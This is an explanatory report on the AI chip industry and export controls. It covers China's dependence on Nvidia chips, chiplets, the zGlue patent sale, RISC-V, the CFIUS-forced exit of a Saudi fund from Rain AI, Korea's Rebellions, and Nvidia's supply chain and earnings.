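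Counting chips also makes China look more self-sufficient than it is, since a weak chip counts as much as a strong one. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, instead estimated that Chinese AI companies got about 24 percent of their computing power by renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centers and another 22 percent from smuggled chips (정, *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존*, 2026). Estimates of smuggling are necessarily rough, but the reaction to November's American rule on remote access suggests that the dependence is real. The Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major models to grow from six months to more than a year if it lost its foreign computing power. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" (ABC News, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, 2026).

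### How chiplets replace smaller transistors

A company that cannot make its transistors smaller can try to use more silicon. This idea was behind China's interest in chiplets, which Lee and Baptista investigated in *Chip wars* (July 2023).

Smaller transistors let a designer fit more on a chip and usually use less energy per operation. With older, larger transistors, the same design needs a bigger chip. Chip size is limited because the machines that print circuits can expose only about 850 square millimeters at a time, and larger chips are more likely to contain a defect.

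For example, suppose a factory's wafers have an average of 0.2 defects per square centimeter, scattered at random, and that a single defect ruins a chip. The chance that a chip of *A* square centimeters has no defects is e^(−0.2*A*). That is e^(−1.6), or about 20 percent, for a chip of 800 square millimeters, and e^(−0.4), or about 67 percent, for one of 200 square millimeters. If the factory tests the small chips and packages only good ones, each working product made from four small chips uses about 1,200 square millimeters of wafer, compared with about 4,000 for one made from a single large chip.

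Packaging then has to make the four chips work as one. The manufacturer places them close together, side by side or in a stack, and joins them with dense wiring so data can move quickly between them. Their total area can exceed that of the largest single chip a machine can print. Apple, Intel and AMD all use the technique, and they also have access to the best transistors.

Chiplets can therefore make up for some of the computing power that a company loses by using older transistors, but they do not make those transistors more efficient. If the older transistors take up three times the area, matching a modern chip takes about three times as much silicon, and the package will use more electricity and give off more heat. Sending data between chiplets also takes more time and energy than sending it within one chip.

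### The zGlue patents

Lee and Baptista traced the patents of zGlue, a struggling Silicon Valley startup with technology for making chips from chiplets more quickly and cheaply. zGlue sold its patents in 2021, and 13 months later they were in the portfolio of Chipuller, a startup in Shenzhen. Using a commercial patent database, Lee and Baptista found that Chipuller had acquired 28 patents that either had belonged to zGlue or came from inventors named on zGlue's patents.

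The patents had gone first to North Sea Investment, a company registered in the British Virgin Islands, and then to Chipuller. Reuters saw documents that showed this, and Chipuller's chairman, Yang Meng, confirmed it. Yang had invested in zGlue in 2015, soon after it started, and later became its chairman. CFIUS, the American committee that reviews foreign investments, had visited zGlue's offices in 2018 because Yang was the company's largest foreign investor.

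Yang said that zGlue's lawyer had discussed the sale to North Sea with CFIUS and the Commerce Department, and that "everything was done very transparently". But a Chipuller spokesperson told Lee and Baptista that neither Chipuller nor the possibility that the patents would end up with a Chinese company had come up in those discussions.

It is unclear whether CFIUS could have stopped the deal even if it had known. Three lawyers who specialize in such cases said a sale of patents alone would not necessarily fall under the committee's authority, because the assets must amount to a US business. CFIUS did not respond. Mike Gallagher, then chairman of the House committee on China, said the case showed an "urgent need to reform CFIUS".

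The sale may have mattered less to China's technical progress than the patents' route there suggests. Patents must publicly explain how an invention works, so Chinese engineers could have read zGlue's without buying them. The buyer gets the right to stop others from using the invention. Employees usually have the practical knowledge that patents leave out, and Yang had been close to the company for years. The case is much better evidence of a gap in American oversight than of a major advance in Chinese technology.

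### The wider evidence on chiplets

In the rest of the investigation, Lee and Baptista examined whether chiplets had become national policy. They reviewed hundreds of American and Chinese patents and dozens of procurement documents, along with research papers, grants and policy papers, and interviewed Chinese chip executives. At least 20 policy documents from local and central governments mentioned chiplets, which officials had barely discussed before 2021. In six tenders over three years, laboratories with ties to the state or the military sought chips made with Chinese chiplet technology. Companies had announced more than a dozen new or expanded factories, worth over 40 billion yuan (about $5.5 billion).

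Huawei had published 30 chiplet-related patent applications and grants in China in 2017. In 2022 it published more than 900.

Patent records are a good way to find out what a secretive industry is trying to do, because they are dated and were not written for a reporter. They are weaker evidence of success. The count for Huawei combines applications with grants, so one invention can appear twice, and companies often patent ideas they never use. Some of the growth may also reflect a change in vocabulary, since chiplets were not new, as Tan, Hsu and Gauthier pointed out in *Chiplets and China* after the story came out.

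The people Lee and Baptista interviewed were hopeful. Charles Shi, an analyst at the brokerage Needham, thought that using chiplets to get around the restrictions "might even work". Yang said China and the United States were "on the same starting line" in chiplet technology, although his company stood to gain if people believed it. He conceded that only a small part of China's large packaging industry was advanced.

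Chinese specialists already disagreed about chiplets. According to Che in *Tech war*, some hoped to combine chips made with a 14-nanometer process, which China had mastered, into products that matched 7-nanometer or even 3-nanometer ones. Wayne Dai, chief executive of the chip design company VeriSilicon, suggested that China could stockpile advanced chiplets before sanctions cut them off and package them later. Another expert told Che that chiplets could improve the performance of Chinese chips but could not replace advanced manufacturing.

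So far, that last view looks closest to the truth. Chiplets work in commercial products, and Blackwood says that combining two processor chips in one package gave Biren better performance and a higher share of usable chips. But the technique uses less silicon only when compared with one very large chip of the same generation. It uses more than a chip with smaller transistors would, and China is short of advanced manufacturing capacity. SMIC is almost full, so if each package needs twice as many chips, customers get about half as many packages.

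Huawei says a method called LogicFolding will let it match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometer process by 2031 with the older chip-printing equipment China already has, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei* (2026). This is the company's own forecast about its products, and Huawei admits that it currently cannot fully meet demand.

### RISC-V

China has also invested in RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions that a processor understands. Lee does not appear to have written about this effort. The main Reuters investigation, *China bets on open-source chips as US export controls mount* (Baptista, 2024), came out after Lee had left for Bloomberg and credits Baptista and the Beijing newsroom. Readers might connect it with Lee because it draws on patents, tenders and academic papers, much as the chiplet story does. Baptista found that Chinese state bodies and research institutes,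 many of them under American sanctions, had put at least $50 million into RISC-V projects between 2018 and 2023.

RISC-V is hard to control because it is an open standard, with no seller to regulate. The two main alternatives, x86 and Arm, belong to companies that need permission to export their most advanced designs to China. Anyone can download the RISC-V specification and build a processor from it without paying or signing anything. The organization that maintains it moved from Delaware to Switzerland after Washington blacklisted Huawei, so the United States cannot stop it from publishing or decide who can join. CSIS's *Sustaining Standards Leadership* argues that Washington's only immediate option would be to bar American companies from helping to write the standard, and that development would probably continue without them. Krste Asanovic, who led the Berkeley team that created RISC-V,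 told Feng, in *Amid U.S.–China chip rivalry*, that China could write its own standard if it lost access to RISC-V.

RISC-V is also only a small part of what a chipmaker needs. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, told Feng that RISC-V was helping Chinese companies innovate faster but did not give them a finished design. They still have to design the processor, write software for it and find a factory to make it. Biren had designed an advanced AI chip by 2022, but the lack of a factory to make it held the company back.

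## Nvidia's challengers, their investors and its suppliers

Chip startups outside China can generally hire TSMC or Samsung to make their products, so they avoid the problem that held back Biren. But they need a lot of money long before they have anything to sell, and the US government sometimes objects to where it comes from. Bloomberg's *US Compels Saudi Fund to Exit AI Chip Startup Backed by Altman* (November 30, 2023) reported one such case.

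### Rain AI's Saudi investor

Rain AI was a small Silicon Valley company that designed AI chips inspired by the brain. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was an early investor. In 2022 Rain raised $25 million in a round with Prosperity7, a $1 billion venture fund owned by Saudi Aramco, the kingdom's oil company, as a lead investor. Bloomberg reported that CFIUS had reviewed the deal and, sometime in the previous year, had told the fund to undo it. Prosperity7 sold its shares to Grep VC, a Silicon Valley investment firm.

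The claim that the government forced the sale rests on unnamed people familiar with the matter. The identity of the buyer comes from the data firm PitchBook. Altman, Rain, Prosperity7 and Grep VC did not reply to questions. CFIUS said it could not comment on transactions it was reviewing, but that it was committed to "all necessary actions within its authority", which neither confirms nor denies the story. American law requires the committee to keep its cases confidential, so reporters can seldom do much better than anonymous sources here. (The copy of the story on BNN Bloomberg, a Canadian channel, credits only Bloomberg News and three reporters who assisted, so it does not document Lee's own role.)

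Bloomberg did not give the committee's reason, but it mentioned Aramco's billions of dollars of investment in China's energy sector and growing American resistance to investors with close ties to China. This background suggests the committee was probably worried that China could get the technology through Rain's Saudi shareholder.

Export controls would have done little to address this worry, because they govern who may receive a product or technical information, and Rain had no product yet. Investment review covers who may own part of a company. An investor with a board seat can see designs and test results years before a chip exists, and may influence the company's choice of customers and partners. Under the 2018 law, CFIUS can review even a minority stake in a company with critical technology if the stake brings a board seat, access to unpublished technical information or a say in decisions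 about the technology. Bloomberg did not report which of these Prosperity7 had.

Forced sales and export rules can't replace each other. After Prosperity7 sold its shares in Rain, Aramco could still have become one of Rain's customers, and only an export rule could have prevented that. Prosperity7 had also invested by April 2022 and held its shares for at least half a year before the forced sale, which could not erase anything it had learned about Rain's designs.

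### Computing inside the memory

Rain was trying to reduce the time and energy that chips use to move data. An ordinary AI chip keeps a model's parameters in memory separate from the circuits that do the arithmetic, so it has to fetch them first. Fetching a number from that memory can take a hundred times as much energy as multiplying it.

Reading data from memory can take far longer than doing arithmetic on it. Suppose a chip generates text for one user with a model that has 70 billion parameters of two bytes each. For each fragment of text, the chip has to read all 140 gigabytes of parameters, which takes 70 milliseconds if its memory delivers 2,000 gigabytes per second. A chip as fast as Nvidia's A100 could do the arithmetic, about 140 billion operations, in about half a millisecond. Its arithmetic units would be idle more than 99 percent of the time. Companies reduce this idle time by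 serving many users at once, so that the chip uses each parameter many times after reading it.

In-memory computing does the multiplication in or right beside the memory cells that hold the parameters. In one version, each cell stores a parameter as an electrical conductance. The chip applies voltages that represent the input, the current through each cell is the product of voltage and conductance, and the currents add up where the wires meet. This greatly reduces data movement, but electrical noise makes the results less exact, and engineers have found such chips difficult to build at scale.

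Rain said its chips, which did not yet exist, could offer 100 times the computing power of GPUs and, for training, 10,000 times the energy efficiency, Wired reported. OpenAI had signed a letter of intent in 2019 to spend $51 million on the chips. Altman was running OpenAI at the time and had personally invested more than $1 million in Rain. According to Data Center Dynamics, Rain told investors it might ship its first chips as early as October 2024.

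OpenAI never bought any of Rain's chips. Palazzolo (2026) explains in *OpenAI Acquired Patents from Altman-Backed AI Chip Startup Following Failed Acquisition* that the letter was not binding and that the purchase depended on a successful trial of the chips. A $150 million funding round collapsed, according to a New York Post report summarized in Telecom Live's *Chip startup Rain AI backed by Sam Altman up for sale*. Rain then looked for a buyer, and OpenAI considered hiring its staff. Rain's executives were told to rank every employee in a spreadsheet. OpenAI did not go ahead, and Rain laid off nearly everyone in June 2025. A few months later, OpenAI bought some of Rain's patents for a price that Palazzolo could not learn.

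The forced sale probably did not kill the company by itself. Prosperity7 sold its shares to another investor, which would have left the $25 million with Rain. Wired's *OpenAI Committed to Buying $51 Million of AI Chips From a Startup*, which drew on Rain's disclosures to investors, reported that the company had enough money to operate through early 2025, about when it ran into trouble. The order did remove a rich backer who might have paid for the next round, and it may have discouraged other foreign funds. But Rain had still not sold a chip eight years after its founding, and it would have had trouble raising $150 million anyway.

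### Rebellions and the Korean market

South Korea's government has helped the country's AI chip startups with money and customers. In February 2023, Lee and Joyce Lee, a colleague at Reuters, reported on the launch of the ATOM, a chip that the startup Rebellions designed and Samsung manufactured (*South Korea aims to join AI race*, Lee and Lee, 2023). The ATOM runs finished models for computer vision and chatbots but cannot train them.

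Rebellions' chief executive, Sunghyun Park, said the ATOM used only about 20 percent of the power of an A100 on those tasks because it was designed for a narrower range of work. The story includes no independent test of this figure. It also doesn't give the chip's speed, so readers can't tell how much energy it saves. If it drew a fifth of the power but took five times as long, it would use as much energy as the A100.

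Rebellions' more immediate problem was finding customers. One analyst estimated that Nvidia chips made up about 86 percent of the computing power of the world's six largest cloud services in December 2022. The Korean government wanted to raise Korean chips' share of the country's data center market from almost nothing to 80 percent by 2030, and planned to spend more than $800 million on research and development over five years. A ministry official told Lee and Lee that only domestic chipmakers would be allowed to bid for two new data centers. "The government is twisting the arm of the data centers," Park said, adding that without this pressure the centers would probably stay with Nvidia.

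Rebellions merged in 2024 with Sapeon, one of the rivals that had planned to bid, and is now worth $2.3 billion, according to Gordon (2026), in *Backed by Samsung, SK Hynix, and the Korean government*. Samsung and its major competitor SK Hynix are both investors, and a state growth fund co-led a $400 million round in March 2026. Park says the government decided it needed "one champion" and asked the country's big chip and telecom companies to help.

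That support makes Rebellions' success hard to interpret. Sales to customers the government lined up show that the policy works, but they are weaker evidence that anyone would choose the chip freely. Instead of power alone, Park now promotes measuring how much text a chip processes per second, per dollar and per watt. This makes sense for inference, where customers care a lot about cost, and it would be a good basis for an independent comparison with Nvidia.

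Park also told Gordon that Rebellions' backers make it "more powerful" than any American rival, but investors do not seem to agree. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Inference chip startup SambaNova valued at $11B in $1B funding round* that SambaNova, an American startup that also makes inference chips, was valued at $11 billion in July 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia rival Etched raises $800M with backing from Jane Street* that Etched, another such startup, had raised $800 million and had $1 billion in signed sales contracts. Etched's investors included a fund linked to TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips.

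All of these sums are small next to Nvidia's profit. Its net income was $65.3 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). At that rate, Nvidia earns $400 million, the amount Rebellions raised in March, about every 13 hours.

### From Nvidia's design to the data center

Nvidia sends its designs to TSMC, which prints the circuits on silicon wafers and cuts the wafers into chips. Each chip then goes into a package with stacks of fast memory. SK Hynix is the world's leading maker of that memory. Foxconn, formally Hon Hai Precision Industry, mounts the packages on circuit boards and builds them into servers with power supplies, cooling and network connections. Cloud companies install the servers in data centers and use them or rent them out.

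A shortage at any one of these steps limits how many working servers get built. In January 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had dinner in Taipei with TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, and its founder, Morris Chang, to discuss the shortage of AI chips. Lee's report on the dinner, *Nvidia billionaire Jensen Huang dines with TSMC execs in Taiwan* (2024), relies mainly on what Huang told reporters afterward. He called scaling up capacity "the single greatest challenge in AI". Huang had good reason to advertise strong demand, but TSMC had also said the week before that it might increase its capital spending. Reuters' *Jensen Huang Schmoozes, Cajoles Taiwan Suppliers* (2026) describes another dinner, which Huang hosted two years later for Taiwanese suppliers, whom he was still asking for more chips.

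The boom reached Foxconn's results by mid-2024. Lee (2024), in *Apple’s top iPhone maker’s new AI server business*, reported that Foxconn's sales for the June quarter rose 19 percent to NT$1.55 trillion (about $48 billion), against the 13.8 percent analysts had expected. Foxconn credited AI servers but did not say how much of the total came from them. The company also assembles most of the world's iPhones, so its total sales are at best a rough guide to AI demand.

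TSMC's sales for the first quarter of 2025 rose 41.6 percent from a year earlier to NT$839.25 billion, or $25.5 billion. The Taipei Times (2025) noted that electronics companies had been stockpiling goods before new American tariffs, so some of the growth was probably demand that came early. Exchange rates also increased the growth in NT dollars, so the rise in US dollars was smaller, at 35.3 percent (TSMC, 2025).

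Nvidia has evidently kept growing very fast despite losing the Chinese market. It announced revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, roughly double the $57 billion of a year earlier, with $107.6 billion coming from data centers. The company expects about $130 billion in the next quarter, assuming no sales of data center processors to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

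Nvidia's supply commitments, broadly what it has promised to pay suppliers for future parts and capacity, rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, more than three times its revenue for the quarter. Commitments this large help Nvidia get the chips it needs and probably make it harder for a startup to get space in the same factories.

### Why it matters that there are so few firms

Controls are easier to enforce when so few firms handle each step, as TSMC's suspension of its work for Biren showed. Foxconn makes most of Nvidia's servers, according to a preview of the 2025 Computex trade show that NDTV lists under Lee and a colleague. Its records could therefore show where a large share of the most powerful chips first went, whereas the brokers who handled Marvell's two-dollar chip left no such records.

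The last step is becoming less concentrated. The largest cloud companies, which Nvidia calls "hyperscale" customers, accounted for $60.1 billion of its data center revenue in the latest quarter. Smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses accounted for the other $47.5 billion, nearly triple the amount a year earlier. By these figures, their share rose from about 31 percent to 44 percent. Any rule about who may rent computing power will have to cover a growing number of operators.

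The earlier steps are still concentrated, but largely outside the United States. *Computex 2025* (2025), a Bloomberg roundup in The Star, called the show a "stark reminder" of Taiwan's central role in the industry. American rules apply to TSMC's factories because the factories use American technology, and enforcement is much easier with Taiwan's cooperation. An earthquake or a Chinese blockade of the island could cut off the supply to everyone, including the governments that rely on these firms to enforce their rules.

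New chip designers don't necessarily change this. A startup that uses TSMC gives customers another choice of chip, but a rule that binds TSMC still applies to the startup's chips. Rebellions is different because Samsung makes its chips. Samsung's factories also depend on American technology, so Washington could extend the same rules to them, but it would need cooperation from South Korea, whose government has invested in Rebellions to make the country less dependent on foreign suppliers.
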